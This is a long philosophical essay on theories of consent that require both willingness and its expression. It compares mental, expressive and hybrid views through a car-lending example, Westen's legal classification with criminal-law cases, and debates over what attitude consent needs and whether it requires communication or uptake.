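# Theories of Consent That Require Both Willingness and Its Expression

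## What consent does and what it might consist of

A person who consents permits someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Surgery, sex, contracts and police searches of a home often depend on consent, as do smaller matters such as borrowing a car or entering someone's house. Philosophers and lawyers broadly agree about what consent does but disagree about what it is. Some hold that it is a state of mind, such as a decision to let the other person go ahead, and others that it is behaviour, such as saying yes or signing a form. Two-part theories, which some writers call hybrid theories, hold that a person consents only if she is willing and also shows that she is.

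The consent-giver is the person whose permission the other party needs, and the consent-receiver is the person or system that needs it. Willingness is the inner state that a theory counts towards consent. Depending on the theory, it is an intention, a choice or mere acquiescence. Expression is outward behaviour that shows willingness or that the consent-giver intends as a sign of it.

### The permission that consent gives

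Suppose Ruth owns a car and her flatmate Ben wants to use it on Saturday. Ben has a duty not to take it, and he owes that duty to Ruth because the car is hers. If she consents, the duty lapses, and Ben can take the car without wronging her, as he would have done without her consent. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) starts from a similar case, in which a traveller who is late for a flight asks to borrow someone's car. By agreeing, the owner temporarily waives the right that the traveller not take the car, and so releases the traveller from the matching obligation.

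Whether Ben had Ruth's consent and whether he acted rightly are separate questions, and a theory of consent has to answer only the first. Even with consent, taking the car might be wrong all things considered, as Renzo points out, if the trip is unimportant and the loan leaves the owner's family badly stuck for several days. Ben may also owe things to other people. If he has promised his mother that he will not drive in snow, Ruth's agreement does not release him from that promise. An act can also be permissible without consent. Keiser's *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022) gives the example of someone who takes a car without asking in order to drive a sick child to hospital. The emergency justifies the act, even if taking the car wrongs its owner.

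Keiser also lists what anything must do to count as consent. It must be about a particular act, so Ruth's agreement to Saturday's drive is not agreement to a week in Scotland. It must change someone else's duties. This distinguishes it from a promise, which places a new obligation on the person who makes it, whereas consent removes an existing one from the person who receives it. It must also come from the consent-giver's agency, in the sense that it responds to her reasons and settles something. Keiser deliberately does not require consent to be an action or to be intentional, since either requirement would decide the debate in advance.

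Wanting the act is not on the list. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, mentions a host who consents to the presence of a guest he would rather not see at his party. Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, asked 1,232 participants what they would infer from expressions of consent in various contexts. Participants took these expressions to convey acceptance of another person's action for the sake of some further end, as when a patient accepts treatment to get well, but they did not think this kind of acceptance was good enough for sex. These findings cannot show what in fact releases anyone from a duty, but they suggest that a theory equating willingness with desire would not fit how people ordinarily use the word "consent".

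### What consent is and what makes it valid

If Ben gets a yes out of Ruth by threatening her, he does not have her permission. The same is true if he lies about where he is taking the car, or if she has a high fever and does not know what she is agreeing to. We can describe what is wrong with her consent in each case without saying what consent consists of. Dougherty (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, separates the question of how informed, free and competent the consent-giver must be from the question of what she must do to give consent in the first place. The second question includes, in particular, whether a mental attitude is enough or some external behaviour is necessary.

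Consent is valid when it releases someone from a duty. Dougherty (2018), in *On Wrongs and Crimes*, treats voluntariness, competence and information as background conditions for validity, and observes that even a complete account of them would not explain what consent is. He also distinguishes invalid consent, where someone tries to consent and fails, from absent consent, where she makes no attempt. Ruth's consent is invalid if she says yes under threat, and absent if the subject of the car never came up and never crossed her mind.

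The validity conditions have a large literature of their own. When people judge whether consent is valid, they seem to care more about whether the person can decide autonomously than about whether she does. In the first study of *Autonomy and the folk concept of valid consent* (2022), which covered sex, medicine and police entry, participants were less likely to regard consent as valid when the person lacked the capacity for autonomous decisions, but not when she had the capacity and did not use it. An objection, however, carries moral and legal force even when it comes from someone who could not have given valid consent, according to *Contentment is not consent*, an article about the confinement of disabled people. If a fever leaves Ruth unable to give valid consent, Ben is still bound by her refusal.

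The two questions overlap somewhat. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* makes understanding a condition of valid consent, then analyses it as an understanding shared by both parties, which it explains in terms of successful communication. On that approach, communication is required as part of what makes consent valid. Separating the questions still makes the rest of the debate much easier to follow, because we can hold one fixed. From here on, we will assume that Ruth is competent, knows what she needs to know and is under no pressure. The remaining question is what has to happen for her to consent.

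### Four theories and four cases

According to the mental view, willingness alone is consent. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, identifies consent with the mental state of waiving one's moral or legal objection to an act. Whatever Ruth says or does to signal that state is evidence of her consent, not part of it, though the presence or absence of such evidence can affect how much Ben is to blame.

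The expressive view holds that the outward act alone is consent. Keiser notes that few philosophers accept it in this pure form, though the usual labels make this easy to miss. What Renzo calls the "behavioural view" requires the consent-giver both to form a mental state and to communicate it, so it is a two-part theory despite its name. Dougherty likewise thinks the most plausible behavioural views include an intention, because without one a person could consent by accident. The pure expressive view is still useful for comparison because it isolates what expression contributes.

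The two-part theory holds that consent requires both willingness and its expression. Goodin (2024), in *Consent as an act of commitment*, reports that many writers hold a similar view, taking consent to be both a state of mind and a communication. Goodin proposes a variant in which consent is two acts, an internal mental act followed by an external performative one.

Finally, the either-suffices view holds that willingness or expression can be enough for consent without the other. Bolinger defends a version on which a person consents if she satisfies the correct core analysis of consent, whatever that turns out to be, or if she communicates that she has done so and does not cancel the message. Bolinger leaves the core open. Silent willingness counts as consent if the core is mental, but not if the core already includes communication, in which case her proposal gives the same verdicts as the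 expressive view. Below, "the either-suffices view" refers to the version with a mental core.

Willingness and expression can each be present or absent, which gives four possible situations.

| | Ruth says yes | Ruth says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth is willing** | Ruth is happy for Ben to have the car on Saturday and tells him so. He takes it. | Ruth decides that Ben may have the car but leaves for the weekend before she mentions it. He takes it anyway. |
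| **Ruth is unwilling** | With her mind on something else, Ruth tells Ben to help himself to the car. She does not mean it. He takes it. | Ruth has not agreed to anything, inwardly or aloud. Ben takes the car. |

The theories sort these situations as follows.

| Theory | Willing, says yes | Willing, silent | Unwilling, says yes | Unwilling, silent | Cells that count as consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
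| Mental view | Consent | Consent | No consent | No consent | 2 |
| Expressive view | Consent | No consent | Consent | No consent | 2 |
| Two-part theory | Consent | No consent | No consent | No consent | 1 |
| Either-suffices view | Consent | Consent | Consent | No consent | 3 |

All four theories agree that Ben has Ruth's consent if she means yes and says it, and that he does not if she neither means it nor says it. Most everyday dealings are one of these two cases, which may explain why people manage well without a theory. The theories disagree only about people who are willing but say nothing, or who say yes but are unwilling.

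The list of theories is also complete, provided that each disputed cell receives a single verdict. The two disputed cells have two possible verdicts each, which makes four combinations, and each theory occupies one of them. Pluralists such as Keiser deny that a cell should receive a single verdict. The table also shows that every rival counts as consent everything that the two-part theory does. So the two-part theory can only be wrong about a disputed cell by implying that Ben lacked a permission he really had.

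Intuitions about the disputed cells vary. Renzo illustrates the willing but silent person with a parent who watches on a security camera as an estranged son goes to take money from the parent's car. The parent has no way to reach him, does not want him to become a thief, and so silently waives the claim to the money. Renzo holds that the son acts disrespectfully by not asking but does not steal, that is, take without consent. Renzo admits that some will disagree and say the parent has merely forgiven the son. The reply is that forgiveness answers a wrong already done, whereas the parent decides beforehand and so prevents the wrong. That reply assumes that a silent decision can change what the son owes, which a two-part theorist denies.

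Bolinger gives an example of someone who says yes without being willing. You tell your flatmate to feel free to borrow your car for the weekend and that the key is on the hook, but you are not really thinking and do not mean to consent. When you come home and find that he has used the car, you cannot fairly protest that he took it without your consent, and most readers will probably agree. The reason may be that you did consent, as Bolinger concludes, or that you did not, but your flatmate is blameless for a mistake that you caused. Both explanations fit, so the case alone cannot decide between the theories.

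The cells record facts about Ruth, not Ben's beliefs. Suppose a third flatmate tells Ben, wrongly, that Ruth has said yes. Ben has good reason to think he has permission, but Ruth has neither agreed nor said anything, so the case belongs in the bottom right-hand cell and there is no consent under any of the four theories. Bolinger likewise finds no consent when a doctor receives a consent form that the patient never signed. The doctor is blameless, but she wrongs the patient by operating and owes compensation.

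It is also unclear what counts as expressing consent. Dougherty discusses a case from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros in which Bill asks on Monday to borrow Sally's car on Wednesday. Sally emails her permission on Tuesday, but Bill does not read the email until Thursday. Whether Sally expressed her consent in time depends on whether expression requires uptake, meaning that the consent-receiver recognizes that consent is being given. The table does not specify whether uptake is required.

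### Agency and observability

Two demands on any theory of consent underlie the disagreement over the two cells. Bolinger states and names both. The agency demand is that consent must be an exercise of the consent-giver's own moral agency. Ruth's rights over her car are hers to relax, so whether she has relaxed them should depend on her. Most writers take this to mean that consent must be intentional. The demand fits well with the usual account of why the power to consent is valuable. Healey (2022) reports in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that the value philosophers cite most often is the autonomy of the person who holds the power.

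Following the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, Dougherty distinguishes two kinds of control over consent. Negative autonomy is the ability to ensure that one does not consent without intending to, and positive autonomy is the ability to ensure that one does consent when one intends to. The mental view gives Ruth both, because her own decision settles whether she consents. A two-part theory protects her negative autonomy just as well but gives her less positive autonomy, since she may decide to lend the car and have no way of saying so.

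The observability demand is that other people must be able to tell whether someone has consented. Ben needs to know because he has an interest in not wronging Ruth by mistake. Third parties need to know too, since the neighbours have some reason to help Ruth get the car back if Ben took it without her consent, but not if she agreed to lend it. If nobody but Ruth could detect her consent, it would change what Ben owes her, but no one else could act on that change.

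The demands conflict in the two disputed cells. When Ruth is willing but silent, she has exercised her agency, but nobody can observe it. When she says yes without meaning it, everyone can observe the yes, but on the usual reading of the agency demand she has not exercised the power to consent. Bolinger rejects that reading. In her view, Ruth's careless yes involves her agency enough, because everyone knows what such words mean and she could easily have avoided saying them. A two-part theory keeps the usual reading and also requires expression, so it appears to meet both demands. Bolinger doubts that it fully meets the second, because Ben hears the same words whether or not Ruth means them.

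## Westen's classification: attitudinal, expressive and prescriptive consent

Criminal statutes also have to deal with the two disputed cells, and they do so in different ways. Peter Westen (2004), in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, sorts the meanings that judges, legislators and scholars give to "consent", and argues that they often switch between them without noticing. His book *The Logic of Consent* treats the same scheme at length. Both works are about criminal law, and the article is almost entirely about rape, where courts most often have to decide questions of consent. Most of his distinctions apply just as well to the case of Ruth's car. Philosophers have borrowed his terms, although he does not add a fifth theory to the four above.

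### Three pairs of meanings

Westen holds that consent, in every sense of the word, involves acquiescing in some way to what another person does. He then draws three contrasts.

Someone consents factually if she actually chooses the act, in her mind or by what she says and does. She consents legally if whatever she does or experiences is enough in law to give the other person a defence. Some jurisdictions say that a minor's consent to sex is no defence, and others say that a minor is too young to consent. These rules have the same effect, but the first uses "consent" in the factual sense and the second uses it in the legal sense.

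Westen calls willingness "attitudinal consent" and the expression of it "expressive consent". Ruth consents attitudinally if she decides that Ben may have the car, and expressively if she tells him so.

Finally, Westen distinguishes actual consent from imputed consent. Actual consent is a choice someone makes, in mind or expression. Imputed consent is a legal fiction in which the law treats someone as having consented when she did not. *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd, 2005), a review of the book, describes several examples. An amateur hockey player who joins a game counts as consenting to a common foul, even if he never thought about it. An unconscious accident victim counts as consenting to a blood transfusion if her doctors reasonably believe that she would have agreed. The fiction can also work against the person whose choice it replaces, as in an old rule, which some jurisdictions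 still had when Westen wrote, that a woman who married consented to any later sex with her husband.

The pairs overlap. All actual consent is attitudinal, expressive or both, and all factual consent is actual. Legal consent has two subsets. One is imputed consent, which counts as legal because the purpose of the fiction is to supply a defence. The other, which Westen calls prescriptive consent, is actual consent given with as much competence, knowledge and freedom as the law requires. Prescriptive consent therefore consists of attitudinal consent, expressive consent or both, together with the law's conditions, rather than being an alternative to them.

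| Kind of consent | What it requires | Ruth and the car |
|---|---|---|
| Factual attitudinal | Acquiescence in mind | Ruth decides, for whatever reason, that Ben may have the car. |
| Factual expressive | An outward sign of acquiescence | Ruth tells Ben that he may have the car. |
| Prescriptive | Either of the above, plus the law's conditions | Ruth decides or says so, and is competent, informed and free enough. |
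| Imputed | No actual acquiescence | Ruth is unreachable, a fire is spreading towards the car, and the law treats her as agreeing that Ben may move it. |

This list of four is a regrouping used in later summaries, such as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Four Concepts of Consent and their Relevance to Sexual Offences* (2015), which relies on reviews and one of Westen's papers. The list is convenient, but it puts prescriptive consent on the same level as its components, which can make prescriptive consent look like an alternative to them.

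### What counts as acquiescence

Westen thinks that any one of three attitudes is enough for factual consent. Ruth may want Ben to have the car regardless of her circumstances. She may prefer lending it to her other options, perhaps because she would otherwise have to drive him to the airport at five in the morning. Or she may be so indifferent that she is willing to leave the matter to him.

Only the first of these is desire in the ordinary sense, so the account can accommodate Bolinger's reluctant host. Indifference is the hardest of the three to accept. Keiser requires consent to settle something, and someone who does not care may not have settled anything, unless she has settled that the other person can decide. Ferzan and Westen (2016), in *How to Think (Like a Lawyer) About Rape*, define acquiescence by the other two attitudes and mention indifference only in a footnote.

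The consent-giver must also understand what she is acquiescing to. Hurd discusses an old Massachusetts case in which a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm. If, as Hurd supposes, she did not realise she was about to get an injection, she did not choose one, even though the doctor had every reason to think she had.

On Westen's account, as Hurd reports it, Ruth can choose something that she could not have prevented. If Ben is going to take the car whatever she says, she can still choose that he have it. She can also choose something that she would never have chosen in better circumstances. If a robber threatens to hurt you and you hand over your wallet because you prefer losing it to getting hurt, you consent factually. You do not consent factually if he wrenches it out of your hand while you hold on as tightly as you can.

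### The conditions that the law adds

The robber may not keep the wallet you hand over, because you lack the freedom that would turn your factual consent into prescriptive consent. Westen argues that we cannot find out how much freedom is enough by asking what someone really wanted. People who give in to pressure typically both want the act and do not want it, since they prefer it to the alternative they face but would refuse without the pressure. This is true of Ruth whether she lends Ben the car because he will otherwise sulk or because he will otherwise hurt her dog. The cases differ because we think she ought to be free from the second kind of pressure. That is a judgement about what Ben may do, and we cannot reach it by learning more about Ruth's preferences.

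Statutes make this judgement in different places. Westen compares three of them.

| Statute | Sense of "consent" | Where the choice lies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1970 | Factual | Attitude |
| England, 1976 | Prescriptive | Attitude |
| Minnesota, 2000 | Prescriptive | Expression |

The Canadian statute, since repealed, made it rape to have sex with a woman without her consent, or with her consent if the man obtained it by threats, by impersonating her husband or by certain kinds of fraud. It therefore used "consent" for a choice that might or might not be a defence. The English statute referred only to a woman who "does not consent", so "consent" meant a choice that met the conditions for a defence. If a woman freely chose to have sex, an English court could simply say that she consented, whereas a Canadian court would have to add that she did so validly or voluntarily. Minnesota, like England,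 used "consent" only for a choice that met the conditions for a defence, but defined it as words or overt actions that indicate agreement.

The difference between the Canadian and English wording need not affect who is guilty. Ferzan and Westen point out that the Canadian statute treated consent as invalid where a current Delaware statute treats it as absent, though both can prohibit the same conduct. Dougherty's distinction between invalid and absent consent is easy to miss in legal texts, because a statute may treat consent given under threat as absent.

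By contrast, the conditions for legally effective consent depend on whether the law looks for an attitude or an expression. In a passage that Hurd quotes, the book says that an attitude has legal effect only if the person has the required competence, knowledge and freedom, while an expression has legal effect if she appears to have them. This makes sense because an attitudinal definition is about whether something happened to her that she did not freely choose, which depends on how free she was. If consent is an expression, the question is what the other person could infer from her behaviour, and he cannot detect pressure that does not show.

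Suppose Ruth's brother threatens to smash her laptop unless she lends Ben the car. Ben knows nothing about the threat, and Ruth smiles as she gives him the key. She lacks prescriptive attitudinal consent because she is not free, but she gives prescriptive expressive consent because she seems to be. Now suppose that Ruth has already happily decided to lend the car. Ben does not know this and threatens her, and she plays along, pretending to be frightened. In this case she has prescriptive attitudinal consent but does not give prescriptive expressive consent.

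### The Texas grand jury

Westen's main example of the confusion between factual and legal consent is a 1992 case in which a man with a knife broke into a woman's home in Austin, Texas. She was afraid that he would stab her or infect her with HIV, and agreed to submit if he used a condom. A grand jury declined to charge him with rape. It gave no explanation, but Hurd mentions an unnamed participant who later said that several members thought the woman had consented by making this bargain.

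Westen thinks that the grand jury was probably confused rather than perverse. The prosecutor was asking whether the woman had consented in the legal sense, meaning that she chose under conditions that justified leaving the choice to her. The jurors may instead have asked whether she chose what she preferred under the circumstances as she saw them. She did, so they would have been right about that. But they were plainly wrong about legal consent, since no jurisdiction regards a choice at knifepoint as free enough. TIME reported that a second grand jury indicted the man. A trial jury convicted him and sentenced him to 40 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Year Sentence for Defendant in ‘Condom Rape’*.

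Westen's diagnosis is a guess about what the jurors were thinking, since jurors who understood the law but made light of the threat would have reached the same decision. But the confusion does occur, including among scholars. Ferzan and Westen find it in the work of the law professor Jed Rubenfeld, who reasons that sex with a consenting minor must be consensual and that the law forbids it for some reason other than a lack of consent. They think he overlooks that a minor can choose to have sex without meeting the conditions for legal consent.

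Westen observes that the woman in the Texas case consented factually in both mind and word. If willingness is as undemanding as his three attitudes allow, she met both requirements of a two-part theory, so requiring expression as well as willingness would not have protected her. Only the condition of freedom explains why she did not give valid consent. A theorist could avoid this conclusion by demanding more of willingness, but that would move a condition of validity into the definition of consent.

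Hurd objects to calling what the woman did consent of any kind. She would keep the word for acquiescence that changes what someone else may do, and giving in at knifepoint gives the attacker no right to anything. Westen wants a term that separates the victim who gives in to a threat from the victim whose attacker physically overpowers her, since their states of mind differ. Hurd replies that this difference doesn't matter, except perhaps in an age that valued a woman's virtue above her life. She allows that the disagreement may be mostly about words, because she could say "acquiescence" where Westen says "factual consent". But if juries confuse the two senses as often as he claims, she thinks that is a reason to stop using the same word for both.

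Hurd seems right about the word "consent", and Westen's later work largely accepts the point. Ferzan and Westen call the actual choice "assent", and use "consent" only for assent given with enough capacity, knowledge and freedom. They also show that the distinction is worth keeping, because a court that finds no assent need not decide which pressures or lies are serious enough to matter. Someone who drives off in Ruth's car while she is asleep does not have her assent, so we don't need a view about threats to decide the case. If Ben gets her to agree by threatening to move out, she does assent, and we have to decide whether he was entitled to make that threat. Ferzan and Westen say that acting without assent is not always worse than acting on assent obtained by a threat. The distinction helps us identify what kind of question a case raises, and Hurd's complaint that it makes no moral difference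 does not count against that use.

### Words, minds and two kinds of harm

Westen uses two cases to compare attitudinal with expressive definitions. In the first, Susan's violent boyfriend threatens to beat her unless she invites a stranger in and performs a sexual act. She hides her fear, and the stranger believes she is willing. In the second, Mark's partner has forced him into sex by torturing him, and intends to do it again the next night. Mark has the house fitted with surveillance equipment and can call for help at any time. He decides to go through with it to get evidence, and pretends to be terrified.

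Westen describes Susan as acquiescing in word but not in mind, and Mark as doing the reverse. This is a little loose by his own definitions. Susan prefers the act to a beating, so she does acquiesce in mind, though not freely. Mark tells his partner he will do anything to avoid more pain, so he does express acquiescence, though not free acquiescence. The cases therefore separate the two forms of prescriptive consent, as the two stories above about threats and Ruth's car do. They differ from Bolinger's example of the careless yes, in which the speaker is under no pressure and does not mean to agree at all.

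The verdicts depend on which definition the law uses.

| Definition of consent | Susan's boyfriend | The stranger | Mark's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Guilty of rape | Had sex without consent, but has a defence if he lacked a guilty mind | Guilty of attempted rape |
| Expression | Guilty of rape | Not guilty, because Susan appeared to agree freely | Guilty of rape |

Westen argues that the attitudinal definition leads to nearly the same results as the expressive one once we take the rest of the criminal law into account. The expressive definition looks fairer at first because it bases guilt on what someone could have known, so the stranger is innocent and Mark's partner is guilty. Under the attitudinal definition, the stranger still escapes conviction because he did not have a guilty mind, and Mark's partner is still guilty of an attempt. The only difference left in punishment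 depends on whether the partner is guilty of the completed offence or only of an attempt.

Westen explains this difference by distinguishing two harms. The primary harm, which rape law chiefly aims to prevent, is having sex without having freely chosen it. The dignitary harm is the disregard a person shows by going ahead when he believes, or ought to realise, that the other person does not want it. Susan suffers both harms from her boyfriend, but only the primary harm from the stranger. Mark suffers only the dignitary harm on the second night. A dignitary harm is more serious when the corresponding primary harm is more serious, which is why contempt for someone's life is worse than contempt for her property.

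A state that defines consent as an attitude reserves its gravest charge for people who cause the primary harm, just as the law reserves "murder" for killers who succeed. A state that defines consent as an expression bases the offence on the dignitary harm alone. Westen compares this second offence with larceny, which a thief commits by taking property with the intention of keeping it, even if the owner gets it back. He concludes that neither definition is the correct one. The choice is a matter of policy and depends on whether the state thinks the resulting harm should affect punishment.

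Philosophers of law also disagree about whether the outcome of an offence should affect its punishment. Andrew Ashworth holds that offenders deserve punishment only for what they intended and were prepared to do, so luck in the outcome should make no difference. Antony Duff holds that the outcome affects what they deserve. Westen draws on both views. He agrees with Ashworth that harm does not increase what an offender deserves, but thinks that a state may reasonably feel relief when no harm occurs and show some leniency. Each state can decide whether to be lenient, and its decision will incline it towards one definition of consent or the other.

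This is a persuasive account of how to grade offences, but it does not settle what consent is. The mental view and the two-part theory disagree about whether Ben wronged Ruth by taking the car after she had silently agreed, and a legislature cannot settle that by deciding how severely to punish him. Ferzan and Westen later separate two questions that the 2004 article treats as one. The first is which definition identifies what makes rape wrong, and both of them favour some version of the internal choice. The second is which definition would protect people better as a legal rule, and here they see a case for requiring outward signs, even though such rules also cover conduct that does not cause the harm.

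They illustrate the first question with a woman who feigns willingness because she fears for her life and a man who has no idea that she is afraid. Under Canadian law, which treats consent as a mental state, she is a victim of rape even if the man is not to blame. Under the law of Washington State, which defines consent by words and conduct, she has not suffered the harm of rape. The Washington result is hard to believe, which suggests that an outward act is not enough for consent, but it does not show that an outward act is unnecessary.

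### What a two-part theorist can take from Westen

Westen does not defend a two-part theory. The book describes an attitude of acquiescence as the core conception of consent and treats expression as an alternative to it, and the article leaves the legal definition to each jurisdiction. He says that consent can be a mental state, an expression or both, but by "both" he means that a person may acquiesce mentally and also show it. None of the statutes he compares requires both. Some institutions may come closer to doing so. Princeton University's conduct rules first define consent by what a reasonable person would take to be willingness, and then require each partner to willingly choose to take part. Ferzan and Westen criticise this as equivocation, but a two-part theorist could read it as stating two requirements.

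If consent needs both an attitude and an expression, then both of Westen's sets of validity conditions seem to apply. Ruth would have to be free and also seem free. Her brother's secret threat would defeat her consent because she is not free, and her pretence of fear would defeat it because she does not seem free. A two-part theorist might reject the second result, saying that any sign of agreement will do as long as the agreement is free. But this would be hard to reconcile with the observability demand, since Ben would then have permission even though everything he could see suggested that he did not.

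The two harms also give a two-part theorist a reason to care about both willingness and its expression. Ben avoids both harms to Ruth only if she has freely agreed to lend the car and he has good grounds to think so. But those grounds need not come from her expression. He might have read her diary, or heard from someone reliable that she has agreed. The dignitary harm therefore explains why Ben needs evidence that Ruth is willing, but the theorist needs a further argument to show that she must have provided it herself.

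Hurd thinks that Westen should have rejected factual expressive consent altogether. He calls the attitude the core conception and finds many faults with the expressive alternative, yet he treats that alternative as a serious rival throughout the book. In her view, people who insist on expression are really proposing how the law should define consent so that it can convict the guilty and clear the innocent. The law already has doctrines of attempt and excuse for that purpose, she argues. Westen later joined Hurd and Alexander in denying, in a reply to Dougherty, that consent requires communication.

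This goes too far as a criticism of the classification. Prescriptive expressive consent consists of an expression together with the conditions that give it legal effect. Without a name for the expression alone, Westen could not describe the Minnesota statute in the same terms as the English one. The criticism has more force against theories that require expression, but half of it supports the two-part theorist. Hurd considers whether "I consent" might be what the philosopher John Searle calls a declaration, an utterance that makes itself true, as an umpire puts a player out by saying "out". She answers that someone with Tourette's syndrome may say "yes" involuntarily, and a beginner in English may mix up her words, and neither has agreed to anything. A two-part theorist can accept these cases, because they show only that expression without willingness is not enough.

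The other half is directed at the claim that expression is necessary. Hurd describes a person who is paralysed and cannot speak, but who welcomes someone's touch. If consent must be an act, this person cannot consent, and Hurd thinks it would be cruel to deny her the power to permit things by her will when it is the only substantial power she has. This is the most extreme form of the loss of positive autonomy that Dougherty describes. A two-part theorist can reduce the number of such cases by counting a blink or a signal from a device as expression, but the theory still implies that someone who can give no signal at all can never consent.

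## What must be willed, what must be shown, and how the two must match

To apply the two-part theory to anything but the easiest cases, we have to know which attitude counts as willingness, what Ruth must do to express it, and how her behaviour must relate to her attitude. People who accept the theory disagree about each of these, so they can disagree about whether Ben had permission even when they know everything Ruth thought and said.

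### Which attitude counts

Hurd identifies consent with an intention that the other person do the act. But suppose Ruth owes Ben a favour. She hopes he will take the bus on Saturday, but she decides that he may have the car and tells him so. She has surely consented, though she does not intend him to drive. In *Permissive consent*, Manson (2016) makes the same point about people who consent reluctantly because their other options are worse. He also follows Alexander in doubting that anyone can directly intend another person's action. Ruth can hope that Ben will drive, but Ben decides whether he does.

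The intention is not enough either. Suppose Ruth wants Ben to take the car without permission, so that she has something to complain about to the landlord. She intends him to take it, but she has not agreed to anything. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022), a review of Dougherty's book on the scope of consent, describes a similar case from the book. A monarch who owns every swan orders a subject to kill one but denies him permission to do so, so the subject will commit treason whether he obeys or refuses.

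Alexander instead favours the attitude of waiving one's right to object, which he also describes as mentally accepting without objection that someone crosses a boundary set by one's rights. Although he calls this a state, Manson reads him as describing an act, because consent could not simply happen to a person. Ruth meets this condition despite her reluctance, since she gives up her complaint about the drive while still hoping that it will not happen.

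A third candidate is the intention to release the other person from a duty. The reluctant Ruth has this intention too, but she can have it only if she believes the duty exists. Ichikawa reports Dougherty's case of a wife who wrongly thinks her wedding vows gave her husband permanent permission for sex. She tells him he does not need her permission, but asks him to have sex anyway. Similarly, if Ruth believes flatmates may use each other's cars without asking, she cannot intend to release Ben from a duty she thinks he does not have. But if she asks him to take the car out on Saturday to charge the battery, he takes it with her consent.

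In this case, Ruth can fit one of Alexander's two descriptions without fitting the other. She cannot knowingly waive a right to object if she thinks she has none, but she can accept Ben's driving without objection. The table shows which of these attitudes she has in each of the three cases.

| Attitude | She permits the drive but hopes he takes the bus | She wants him to take the car so that she can complain | She asks him to drive, thinking he needs no permission |
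|---|---|---|---|
| Intending the other's act | Absent | Present | Present |
| Accepting the act without objection | Present | Absent | Present |
| Intending to release him from a duty | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Does she seem to consent? | Yes | No | Yes |

Accepting the act without objection gives the right result in each case, so it is the best candidate for the inner half of a two-part theory. It also settles something, as Keiser requires, whereas it is less clear that the indifference Westen allows does so. Even people who think that consent is wholly mental have not settled on one attitude. Alexander, Hurd and Westen acknowledge in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that each of them has a slightly different one in mind.

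### Attempt, evidence and uptake

Dougherty credits Tadros with separating two questions that earlier writers tended to treat as one: whether consent requires outward behaviour, and whether the consent-receiver has to understand that behaviour. This gives three possible requirements, from weakest to strongest. Under the attempt view, which Tadros favours, the consent-giver must try to communicate but need not succeed. Under the public-evidence view, she must publicly express herself in a way that gives the consent-receiver sufficient evidence that she intends to release him from his duty. Under the uptake view, she must try to communicate and he must realise that she is consenting.

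The order is approximate, because Ben could see a sign too faint to be sufficient evidence and still guess correctly that Ruth means yes. But in most ordinary cases, someone who meets a stronger requirement also meets the weaker ones.

Dougherty classes the attempt view as a mental view, although it sounds like a view about behaviour, because of an example that Tadros himself gives. According to Tadros, someone who believes that she can communicate by telepathy can consent by trying to send her message, even though she does nothing that anyone else could observe. If she knew that she could not communicate, she could not consent at all. A rational person's attempt will nearly always involve some behaviour because of how people communicate, but this requirement is not part of the view. Renzo classes the same view as a weak form of the behavioural view. Dougherty's classification is more useful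 for a two-part theorist, since adding a bare attempt to willingness only adds a second mental condition.

Tadros argues that consent requires at least an attempt to communicate. Ben's duty not to take the car limits what he can treat as an option when he plans his Saturday. So to release him, Ruth must intend to change how he deliberates. She cannot do this without communicating with him, and she cannot intend what she believes to be impossible, so she must intend to communicate. This would explain why it sounds incoherent for her to say that she consents but means to keep it secret from him.

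Dougherty replies that someone can try to change another person's duties without trying to change how he deliberates. Ferzan, who holds the mental view, might see a neighbour about to cross her lawn, have no way of calling out, and decide that it is all right with her. She is trying to consent, whether or not she succeeds, without trying to communicate. Tadros may mean instead that people should be able to find out what their duties are, but this favours the stronger requirements. Ben can find out more easily if Ruth must give him evidence, and if consent requires uptake, he will always know. Dougherty thinks it would be ad hoc to appeal to Ben's knowledge and then require only an attempt to communicate, which may never reach him.

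Tadros argues against the uptake view with an example. Smith asks to borrow Jones's shirt, Jones mumbles something, and Smith is unsure whether he has consent. Tadros takes this uncertainty to show that there is a fact about whether Jones consented, which does not depend on whether Smith understood him. Dougherty points out that Smith might be confused about how consent works, in which case his uncertainty would prove nothing. Tadros explained in correspondence that he meant Smith is right to be unsure. Smith knows that he did not understand the reply. If consent required him to understand it, he could conclude that Jones had not consented and would have no reason for doubt.

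This version of the argument is valid, but a defender of the uptake view will reject its starting premise. She will say that Smith should be unsure only whether Jones was trying to consent, and that he can already conclude that Jones did not succeed. Dougherty considers this a stalemate, which seems right, because the case looks like a counterexample only to someone who already doubts that consent requires uptake.

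Sally's email, which Bill reads the day after he needs her car, raises a similar problem. Tadros thinks that she consented when she sent it on Tuesday and that Bill found out later, whereas the uptake view seems to imply that she consented on Thursday, when it was too late. Dougherty answers with the philosopher Hallie Liberto's account of delayed promises. In her example, Bertha posts a letter to Adam promising to be faithful, and spends a night with her former boyfriend before the letter arrives. Most people would say that she broke her promise, though Adam did not yet know she had made it.

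Liberto explains this while still requiring uptake. In her view, a promise can bind Bertha from the moment she sends it, provided that Adam eventually takes it up. If Bertha had intercepted the letter, she would never have been bound. Dougherty argues that consent could work the same way. By reading the email on Thursday, Bill would make it true that he was permitted to use the car on Wednesday.

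This saves the uptake view from the example but creates other problems. On Wednesday, nobody can know whether Bill is wronging Sally, because it depends on whether he will open an email. Liberto also allows people to retract a promise before uptake. If the same is true of consent, Sally could delete the email from Bill's inbox on Wednesday night and make it wrong for him to have taken a drive he has already finished. Bertha's retraction affects only her own obligations, whereas Sally's would change whether Bill's past action was wrong. Renzo denies that anyone can give or revoke consent to past conduct, because this would leave other people unable to respect one's decisions.

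Tadros also argues that the uptake view reduces the consent-giver's control over what others owe her. He objects to the public-evidence view with a case in which a woman agrees to sex in a language she wrongly thinks her partner understands, so they don't have sex. Tadros thinks she has consented, and that both of them may value this for the sake of their relationship. Dougherty replies that they can value the fact that she wanted to have sex and tried to permit it, and that a permission does not come into existence just because it would be valuable.

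Dougherty's earlier view, described in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (2019), was that consent always requires public behaviour, but requires communication only when the stakes are high. In the later book, Dougherty requires behaviour but not uptake.

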